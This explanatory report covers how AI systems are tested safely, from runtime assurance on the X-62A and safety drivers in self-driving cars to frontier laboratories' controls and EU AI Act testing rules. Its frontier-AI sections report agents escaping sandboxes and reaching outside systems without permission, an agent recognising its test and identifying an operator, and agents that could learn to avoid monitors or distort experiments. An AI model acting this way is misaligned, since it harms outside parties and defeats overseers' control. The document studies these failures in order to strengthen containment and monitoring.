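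The US Air Force has used a similar mechanism to protect human pilots since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out, and the Air Force credits it with saving several lives. The system intervenes only at nearly the last moment so that it doesn't interrupt deliberate low flying.

Runtime assurance also makes frequent updates easier. If the monitor, switch and fallback can keep the jet safe whatever the AI agent does, engineers can replace the agent without repeating all the work on the other three parts. They still have to check that the new agent can't interfere with those parts.

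### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reports that its design lets engineers change the software quickly between flights.

The AI agents began in simulation. In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held simulated dogfights in which one agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. In December 2022, agents flew a real jet, the X-62A, against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems but said that some results differed from the simulations. In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes.

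Each flight had a safety pilot who could disengage the agent. According to FlightGlobal, DARPA said the safety pilots never had to intervene in the dogfight trials. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat during a series of combat manoeuvres. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Newer missile-evasion tests still carry test pilots, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

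The jet also has an automatic safeguard. Research aircraft of this type disconnect the experimental software when it exceeds set limits, and the safety pilot then flies with the ordinary controls. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the trusted fallback includes a human pilot.

According to Lockheed Martin, the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that in an earlier campaign, engineers switched from one set of algorithms to another in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for two separate programmes within hours of each other.

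Civil certification could not have kept up with this. For the most critical airliner software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that meets it and test that code thoroughly against the requirements. They cannot trace a neural network's requirements to specific code in this way, because its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training. Significant changes to certified software also need fresh evidence.

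The Air Force approves its own test flights, and it could accept less evidence about the agents because it controlled the other test conditions, with one aircraft, trained pilots, restricted airspace and a backup that did not depend on the agent. Like the Army's interim authorization to test software, the arrangement let an unproven system run in real conditions without anyone having to rely on it.

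The flights therefore show that the test method worked, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the agents fail. Even if all 21 flights had needed no interventions and used the same software, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

### Standards for machine learning in aviation

Aviation authorities are still working out how to certify machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts applications into three levels according to how much the AI does. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team, and level 3 AI is highly autonomous. EASA published guidance for the first two levels in 2024 and proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

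In a 2024 roadmap for AI in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes starting with less critical uses. It also distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. A model that has stopped learning is much easier to certify because the version that flies is the one engineers tested.

An international committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has also been drafting a common process for developing such systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025, and the first edition was to cover only models that developers train in advance on labelled examples. It would not cover a model that learned to fly by trial and error, as many dogfighting agents did.

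Runtime assurance is further along. In 2017, the standards body ASTM published F3269, which covers limiting the behaviour of complex aircraft functions in this way. It may let developers avoid having to certify a neural network directly, at least for functions with a clear limit and a reliable fallback.

### When the safety driver stops watching

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

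This problem gets worse as a self-driving car improves. If a car averages 30 mph and needs help once every 10,000 miles, its safety driver will wait about 333 hours between emergencies, or more than eight working weeks, and then have to respond within seconds.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly.

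Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, so the two systems wouldn't interfere. The only backup was an inattentive safety driver. California now requires safety drivers to monitor the vehicle or otherwise stay aware of the situation, but requiring drivers to be alert doesn't ensure they stay alert for eight weeks. Cameras that detect when a driver looks away, shorter shifts and a second person in the car would all help.

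### When there is no safe fallback

Runtime assurance needs a fallback that works in the time available. With a 1.5-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 29 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 128 metres from 65 mph. If the monitor on a truck travelling at 65 mph first detects an obstacle 80 metres ahead, the fallback can reduce the force of the crash but can't prevent it by braking alone.

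Stopping may be dangerous. A truck that halts in the fast lane of a motorway has reached a stable, stopped condition, but the traffic behind it may not be able to stop. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Remote driving is also limited, because a truck at 65 mph travels almost 15 metres during even a half-second delay in the connection.

The monitor can also fail. It can check an aircraft's minimum height with ordinary instruments, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a monitor for a self-driving car usually needs AI to recognise other road users. If its cameras and training data are similar to the driving system's, it may overlook the same pedestrian. They suggest layers of protection with different designs, ending in simple mechanisms that engineers can check thoroughly. One layer could be a radar system that brakes for any large object directly ahead, though it might also brake for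 harmless objects.

Zheng and colleagues propose that perception software report high uncertainty when conditions fall outside its assumptions, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. The proposal is part of a research agenda, and it would not help when the software makes a mistake but reports low uncertainty.

### From supervised to unsupervised driving

A car with a good record under a safety driver may do worse without one, because the driver's takeovers hide some of the car's mistakes. California's reports don't reveal all of these mistakes, since they cover only takeovers in response to a system failure. They leave out early, precautionary takeovers, which may also prevent crashes.

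Besides preventing crashes, safety drivers can talk to a police officer, follow a hand signal around a burst water pipe or move a stuck car. Companies that run driverless cars give some of this work to remote staff, who may be able to handle ten cars but not a thousand.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars are designed to handle dark traffic lights but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed. A few test cars with safety drivers would probably not have revealed this weakness.

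California's separate driverless stage partly addresses this problem by requiring another 50,000 miles with no one in the driver's seat. But ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in 50 days, perhaps without encountering a power cut. The company would learn more about its remote support by expanding the fleet in steps and sending many test requests for help at once.

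## When does a research system need the strictest controls?

A research system needs the strictest controls when it could cause severe harm, has some route to the outside world, and there is not yet good reason to trust it. *Frontier AI* models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, may be able to do serious harm months before release, while their developers are still training them to behave safely and testing them with safeguards switched off. They can therefore be more dangerous before release than after, whereas cars, aircraft and medical tools usually become more dangerous as they leave the laboratory, because their failures can reach more people.

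### Why the usual order reverses

A frontier model learns most of what it knows early in training, from enormous amounts of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and carry out long tasks. Developers do much of this through *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Partway through this later training, a model may already be good at breaking into computers but not yet have learned when to refuse. It also has to act in order to learn, so an agent learning to repair software must run commands during training, whereas the X-ray program only produces scores.

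Safety tests add to the danger because testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to find out what a criminal could get out of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing its most serious risks, calls for tests with the best available tools on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could misuse such a version and that outsiders might also get access to it. The public never receives this version, so the most dangerous form of a model may exist only inside the laboratory.

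In 2026, AI agents being tested at several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reached outside systems without permission, The Indian Express reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such an accident is like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

Internal deployment, in which a developer's staff use an unreleased model for practical work, carries a further risk. OpenAI employees can give a model at this stage access to more of the internet, the company's messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Staff also use these models to build their successors. Transformer suggests, without reporting a case, that a model could quietly distort the experiments it helps with, which would be hard to detect from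 outside the company.

Most research systems are nothing like this, and applying a frontier laboratory's rules to a system such as the X-ray program would waste effort. Developers of frontier models have therefore based their strictest rules on what a model can do.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. It covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

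| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the process itself with laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
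| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| General rule | Security controls during development, and safeguards before deployment | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model |

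The general rule lets safeguards wait until a High model has users, because such a model makes existing dangers worse, mostly through the people who use it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a model with Critical cyber abilities, and a model could attack that infrastructure before it had any customers.

A model with High cyber abilities is an exception because it needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment as well as before release. OpenAI explained in 2025 that such a model might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring if it could also work for long periods without direction.

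Even so, the events of 2026 suggest that OpenAI's threshold for moving a model from High to Critical was too high for agents. OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical when its agents caused their first publicly known breach in July. By the framework's own standard this was arguably not a failure, since nobody died and the damage was far below hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company that applies its strictest development rules only to catastrophic risks also needs rules for ordinary break-ins.

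A threshold also works only if somebody notices that a model has crossed it. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because better tools or instructions may draw out abilities that the test missed. A model can also become more capable between tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research non-profit METR, compares three developers' policies and finds that they typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests before deployment, but it requires testing an unfinished model only if the company's forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk during development.

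OpenAI had also not yet worked out which controls would be good enough for a model at Critical, the framework's strictest level, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that a coming model called Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, and it confirmed that classification in September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, some Astra training and evaluation continued in environments that met new, stricter standards, while many other workloads stayed paused. Whether that counts as a halt depends on whether the new standards were the missing Critical ones. OpenAI was writing the standards and deciding whether it had met them while it also wanted to finish the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026)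 reports that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than that competitor, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

### Internal use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Small experiments can go ahead without a safety case, so someone has to decide when internal use has become large-scale.

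Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now relies less on fixed thresholds. It publishes regular Risk Reports that compare the dangers of its models with the safeguards in place, for both internal and external use. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it no longer promises to do so if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

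Suppose each company had an unreleased model that could do most of its researchers' work. OpenAI would have to decide whether the model was High, which calls for strong security, or Critical, which could stop development. Google DeepMind would need a safety case before giving the model to thousands of employees. Anthropic would have to explain in a Risk Report why it considered the risk acceptable. OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written because it can stop development. Anthropic's gives outsiders more reasoning to examine, but its reports are published every few months, so staff could have been using the model for weeks before one came out. Each company makes the final decision itself.

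### RAND's security levels

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on other computers without the developer's monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. The weights become worth stealing as soon as the model is capable, which may be long before release. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, defines five levels of protection, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

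| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state in a routine operation | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
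| 5 | A leading state in one of its highest-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google DeepMind uses these levels in its framework. It recommends level 2 for models that could help considerably with weapons or cyber-attacks, level 3 for models that could accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. In 2024, RAND did not think anyone could reach level 5 without years of work and help from national security agencies.

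A high security level is inconvenient for research. If only a few people can access the weights, and only through a narrow interface, a researcher who wants to try an unusual experiment may have to wait for permission. This is a reason to apply the highest levels only to the few models that justify them.

The RAND scale measures how well a laboratory protects its model weights from theft, not how well it contains an agent. A thief has to break in from outside, while an agent already runs on a machine that its developers gave it, often with working passwords. A laboratory could therefore protect its weights very well from foreign spies and still run an agent in a weak sandbox.

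### What OpenAI changed

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It isolated untrusted code more strongly and removed standing permissions that staff and software didn't need, according to Help Net Security.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Whenever one of its more capable models uses tools in training or evaluation, software now examines the model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or part of a word). The software passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the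 alert is false.

An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. If it took one action every ten seconds, that would be 360 actions. Monitoring at this speed could interrupt a long operation but might not prevent a short one, so the sandbox still has to contain the agent until it is stopped. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. Most of the hour would therefore be spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

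After another containment failure on 20 September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. When it resumed on 1 October, the models no longer had live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practise using a browser without accessing real sites.

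A modern research cluster is hard to disconnect completely. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for measurements, logs and logins. It then had its own agents attack these connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened the network further, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that complete isolation is still not feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

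OpenAI also said publicly that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass security, but monitoring records can't confirm this because they don't include missed attempts. The exercises with hostile agents are better evidence, because OpenAI knows what it told those agents to do and can check whether the monitors detected it. These exercises test only the methods that today's agents use, and OpenAI acknowledges that stronger models may find others.

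#### Three stages and two reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) organises these measures into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

OpenAI isolates a model most strictly at the start, as with the X-ray program, but here the isolation also protects the outside world from the model. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be confident about the model's *alignment*, the degree to which the model reliably does what its developers intend. Employees and customers later need the model to reach real files and websites, so OpenAI has to open the sandbox and rely more on alignment and on limits built into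 the surrounding software.

The review before internal deployment may matter more than the one before release, because internal deployment is when the model first leaves the sandbox. Reviewers have to establish that the model will behave well with real access, but all their evidence comes from tests in which it had none. The usual solution would be a supervised field test, in which a few employees could use the model on unimportant work, with few permissions, before the rest of the company did.

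Monitoring also depends partly on what the model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI gives the example that a model is easier to monitor if its intention to cheat appears in its written reasoning than if it is left out. The company therefore tests how well monitors can read a model during training and again before deployment. A new version that was harder to read might need a stronger sandbox even if its behaviour looked the same.

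OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The policy is a clear improvement on rules that focused on release, but it is recent, and most of what the public knows about how it works in practice comes from OpenAI.

### The AI Security Institute's pause

AISI, a British government body, tests frontier models, often before release. Its *Incident Report* says the institute tests them under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

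AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluation activity after tightening controls on internet access, starting to monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsidering how it designed the tests and their surroundings. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI describes as a first phase.

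Testing needs stricter controls when it departs from normal use, because the conditions that make a test informative also make it dangerous. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that both companies objected that the tests did not represent normal use. This is a fair point about their products, since customers would not have received those versions with those safeguards removed. But people outside the test still had to deal with the agents' actions, however a commercial version would have behaved.

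### The ten practices of NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint advice on incidents in training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The term therefore doesn't imply that the systems are superhuman.

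The National Law Review summarises the ten practices, which fall into five phases.

| Phase | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Minimum permissions, a short list of permitted network addresses, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Separate checks on the model, its software, the machine and the network |
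| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence<br>6. Stop the activity | Saved copies of the model, automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | A replay of the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Notify affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly | Timelines and transcripts for the victims' own investigators |

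The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their environments. A team with a month-old agent for software maintenance would therefore assume that one of its settings was wrong, and limit what the agent could do with the mistake. The team would run the agent on a machine that could be deleted after one use, and keep the logs where the agent couldn't edit them. Before starting, the team would assess the risks, and its leaders would have to accept those that remained. One assessment could cover many similar runs, which makes the requirement practical for a team that starts hundreds a week.

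The advice on recovery addresses a problem specific to machine learning. If an agent misbehaves during training, a careless correction could teach it to misbehave less visibly. For example, if the team penalises the agent whenever a monitor catches it using a forbidden password, the agent might learn either to stop using such passwords or to avoid the monitor. The agencies want developers to plan a recovery that neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect.

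### Delay, computing power and realism

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though they covered different work. Help Net Security also reports substantial engineering work and significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI says its new requirements slow model releases.

The August monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget that monitored all of its work could do about 83% as much as before (1 ÷ 1.2). This is a considerable loss for a company short of chips, but hardly prohibitive. The estimate doesn't include the attacks on OpenAI's own systems, in which its agents processed hundreds of billions of tokens.

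Despite his comparison with a falling aircraft, Adler has doubted whether full disconnection would be worth it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, summarises his argument that researchers would practically have to move into the data centres. He also questioned whether one company acting alone would gain enough safety to justify the burden. An OpenAI security engineer added that thousands of researchers constantly build and change training environments that need many different tools. OpenAI's compromise avoids some of these difficulties by cutting off the models while keeping a few connections for the people and systems around them. OpenAI was also not entirely alone, since Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks earlier.

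The loss of realism is harder to estimate. A stored web page doesn't change, answer an email or lock an account after three wrong passwords. An agent trained only on stored pages will first encounter these behaviors during internal deployment, which is a clear distribution shift. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, but it would obviously benefit if that were true.

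Tests of dangerous abilities could be falsely reassuring if they are too unrealistic. An agent without internet access can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool, so it may perform worse in the test than it would for a criminal. If the lower score kept the model below a threshold, the laboratory would apply weaker safeguards because it had tested more cautiously. Testers can reduce this error by putting likely tools and documents in the sandbox and by treating a score just under the threshold as if it were over.

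An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was. An imitation internet probably gives an agent more clues that it is in a test.

These problems don't justify returning to open access for unproven agents. A laboratory could widen access in steps, starting with stored pages, then working copies of websites, and then a few real sites whose owners had agreed to take part, all through a monitored connection. According to Engadget, OpenAI will restore broader access once its safeguards justify it, but the company has not said which improvements would be enough. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it restored access because its safeguards were good enough or because it no longer wanted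 to wait.

### Who the rules protect

Most of these rules are voluntary. Some legal duties exist, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework that relates its practices to Californian and European law. But the ten practices are expressly not legal guidance, and AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the goodwill of the laboratories it tests. A laboratory that disliked the results, or the publicity after an incident, could stop cooperating.

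Voluntary advice can still gain some force. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the ten practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If they are right, the advice would help mainly after someone had suffered a loss and could afford to sue.

The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga makes a more specific criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts about 30 incidents disclosed by four laboratories between July and October 2026, roughly half of which reached an outside party. The practices are written mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but none of the affected organisations was doing either at the time. Mitiga sells security services to the kind of company he wants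 to protect, but his examples are concrete.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. They count an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it through prompt injection. So if an agent deletes a supplier's files on its own initiative, that is a control incident, but if a malicious email caused the deletion, it isn't. The distinction helps a laboratory because it has to fix a different fault in each case, but the supplier loses the same files either way.

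His other main example is notification. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Such a company would have had six days to save its logs after OpenAI's notice, and would already have lost them by the time Google confirmed the breach. The eighth practice tells laboratories to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. This advice would be much more useful if it set a fixed deadline of a few days for a first warning, even if the laboratory could not yet explain what its agent had done.

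The Mitiga executive advises companies to keep logs for longer, record what agents do in the company's own systems, and cancel any access an agent has obtained. These precautions are sensible for a business that uses agents, but harder to demand of a small organisation that has never bought one and would have to pay for them because of experiments in someone else's laboratory. The ten practices may later cover more than laboratories, since NIST has said future phases could address agentic systems more broadly.

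## What does the law require before and after release?

Most laws written for AI begin to apply when a developer sells a system or puts it into use. Until then, the developer mainly has to obey laws not specific to AI, such as those on privacy, medical research and computer crime. The European Union's AI Act broadly follows this pattern, but it also regulates some tests before release. The EU and California also place duties on developers of frontier models, and these duties can begin before anyone outside the company uses the model.

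The AI Act puts most of its requirements on *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift. The X-ray program would probably be high-risk as a medical device. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

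### Two exclusions for research

The law's original text, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system before its release, even if the developer intends to sell it, but does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

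Suppose a university builds a program that measures lungs on X-rays for a study of air pollution. It can use the finished program for years under Article 2(6), as long as the purpose remains purely scientific. A company developing a similar program on archived images can rely on Article 2(8) only until it sells the program or a hospital starts to use it.

Article 2(8) excludes more than the voluntary UK cyber code, which excludes only academics. Neither exclusion depends on what a system can do. Other laws still apply, so a team that trains its model on identifiable patient images has to comply with EU data protection law from the first day.

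### The conditions for a field test

The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system complies with the Act. A test that meets the legal conditions does not count as release, so the developer does not first have to meet every requirement for a finished high-risk product. For tests outside a regulatory sandbox, Article 60 sets the conditions:

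- The developer writes a test plan that covers the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. It submits the plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale.
- The authority approves the plan and the test. If it does not answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the test as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
- The developer registers the test in an EU database. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex IX*, the entry includes an identification number and the developer's contact details. The public can see the entry only if the developer agrees.
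- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
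- After a serious incident, the developer reports it and reduces the danger immediately, or else suspends or ends the test. The authority can inspect without warning and can stop the test itself.
- The developer remains liable for any damage under ordinary EU and national law.

Article 15 applies to the finished high-risk product and requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The developer must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup or a fail-safe mode. If it continues to learn after release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data for later versions. Where appropriate, the developer must also guard against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attacks that extract confidential information.

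For the X-ray program, this might mean declaring a sensitivity of 98%, returning automatically to the usual reading order after a fault, and checking each month's corrected diagnoses for planted images. The Act sets no such figures. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late.

Article 60 mostly controls the conditions of a test rather than the quality of the product, which Article 15 covers. That focus makes sense while nobody knows how good the product is. But Article 60 has no separate cybersecurity requirement, even though a system in a field test may already have live connections and influence real decisions. An authority could ask about security when it reviews the test plan, but an understaffed office might let the 30-day review period pass without asking.

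The reversibility condition also suits some systems better than others. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected. The X-ray program's ranking can make a patient wait, and the hospital can't undo that delay, so the condition is useful there only if a radiologist can overrule the ranking in time.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several of its dates, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

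| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, including Article 15, for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A regulatory sandbox available in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Field tests under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For now, this seems to make the Act stricter about testing some systems than about selling them. In November 2026, a company needs a plan, approval and consent to test its hiring software on real applicants, but a company selling the same software does not yet have to comply with Article 15. The legislators also postponed the article that defines high-risk systems, so a company might argue that no system is subject to Article 60 yet. Privacy and discrimination law apply in both cases.

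Companies that sell early keep some of this advantage. If a system is lawfully on the market before the high-risk duties begin, those duties apply only after a significant change in its design. The same rule covers later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendments leave open whether retraining is a significant change in design, so it is unclear whether the duties would apply to an early system that its developers retrain every month.

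The amendments also reduce duplicated work. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the security part of Article 15. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal protection, so that developers don't also have to meet a similar AI Act requirement.

#### Field tests of regulated products

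Article 60 originally covered only Annex III uses. It now also covers several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices, toys and lifts, but the laws on testing those products still apply. A field test of the X-ray program might therefore have to meet both Article 60 and the EU's rules for medical devices.

The new Article 60a covers cars, aircraft, ships and trains, as well as machinery, which the amendments moved into this group. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that few other parts of the Act apply directly to these products.

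Each member state can choose whether to allow tests under Article 60a. If it does, it must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission before using it. Developers then agree a plan with the relevant authority. Most of the Article 60 conditions carry over, including consent, the time limit and liability, but the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible does not. The text gives no reason for this omission, though some decisions, such as when a car brakes, cannot be reversed.

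Consent is also hard to apply to vehicles, because testers can get signed forms from passengers but not from pedestrians. The Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test, which seems to leave pedestrians out.

Article 60a is also hard to reconcile with older laws. Tests must comply with the existing law on the product, but that law must not prevent Article 60a from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A carmaker and a regulator could easily disagree about which vehicle rules don't apply to a test.

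### Where does research end?

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) argues that the research exclusions assume a clear separation between research and practical use, which modern AI research often lacks. The paper tests the wording on hypothetical cases, so its conclusions are legal arguments, not predictions based on court decisions.

#### A silent trial in a hospital

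Meszaros and colleagues argue that a silent trial of a diagnostic program, such as the X-ray program, may need to follow the rules for field tests, even though it looks like development before release because no score affects a patient. They point out that the Act's definition of real-world testing depends on whether the team is testing the system for its intended purpose, and doesn't mention whether doctors see the results. The Act also never defines "real-world conditions". On their reading, a trial that checked only the hardware or the data connection might not need to follow those rules.

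If they are right, silent trials in Europe would become considerably harder. The hospital would need approval from the market surveillance authority and consent from each patient whose image the program scored, even if an ethics board would have waived consent. Emergency patients too ill to sign a form might be missing from the results, although they are the most important patients for the program to find. The six-month limit would be less of a problem, since the silent trials of deterioration models described earlier were shorter on average.

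The opposite reading is also reasonable. A patient whose care doesn't change hardly participates in a test, and a research machine that works on copied images may still count as a laboratory. If the team waited a day and ran the program on the same images as archived data, Article 2(8) would probably cover the work, and it would be odd for a one-day delay to decide whether the article applies.

A better rule would depend on whether anyone can act on the outputs, and would leave the privacy of the images to data protection law. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a hospital would be wise to ask the authority before it starts.

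#### A system declared only in part

In another hypothetical case, a company splits a diagnostic platform into three systems and declares a field test only for the one that prepares the images. The other two, which make the diagnoses, stay in the laboratory under Article 2(8) but benefit indirectly from the live conditions. The company could learn how its diagnostic models perform on current patients without declaring that it is testing them.

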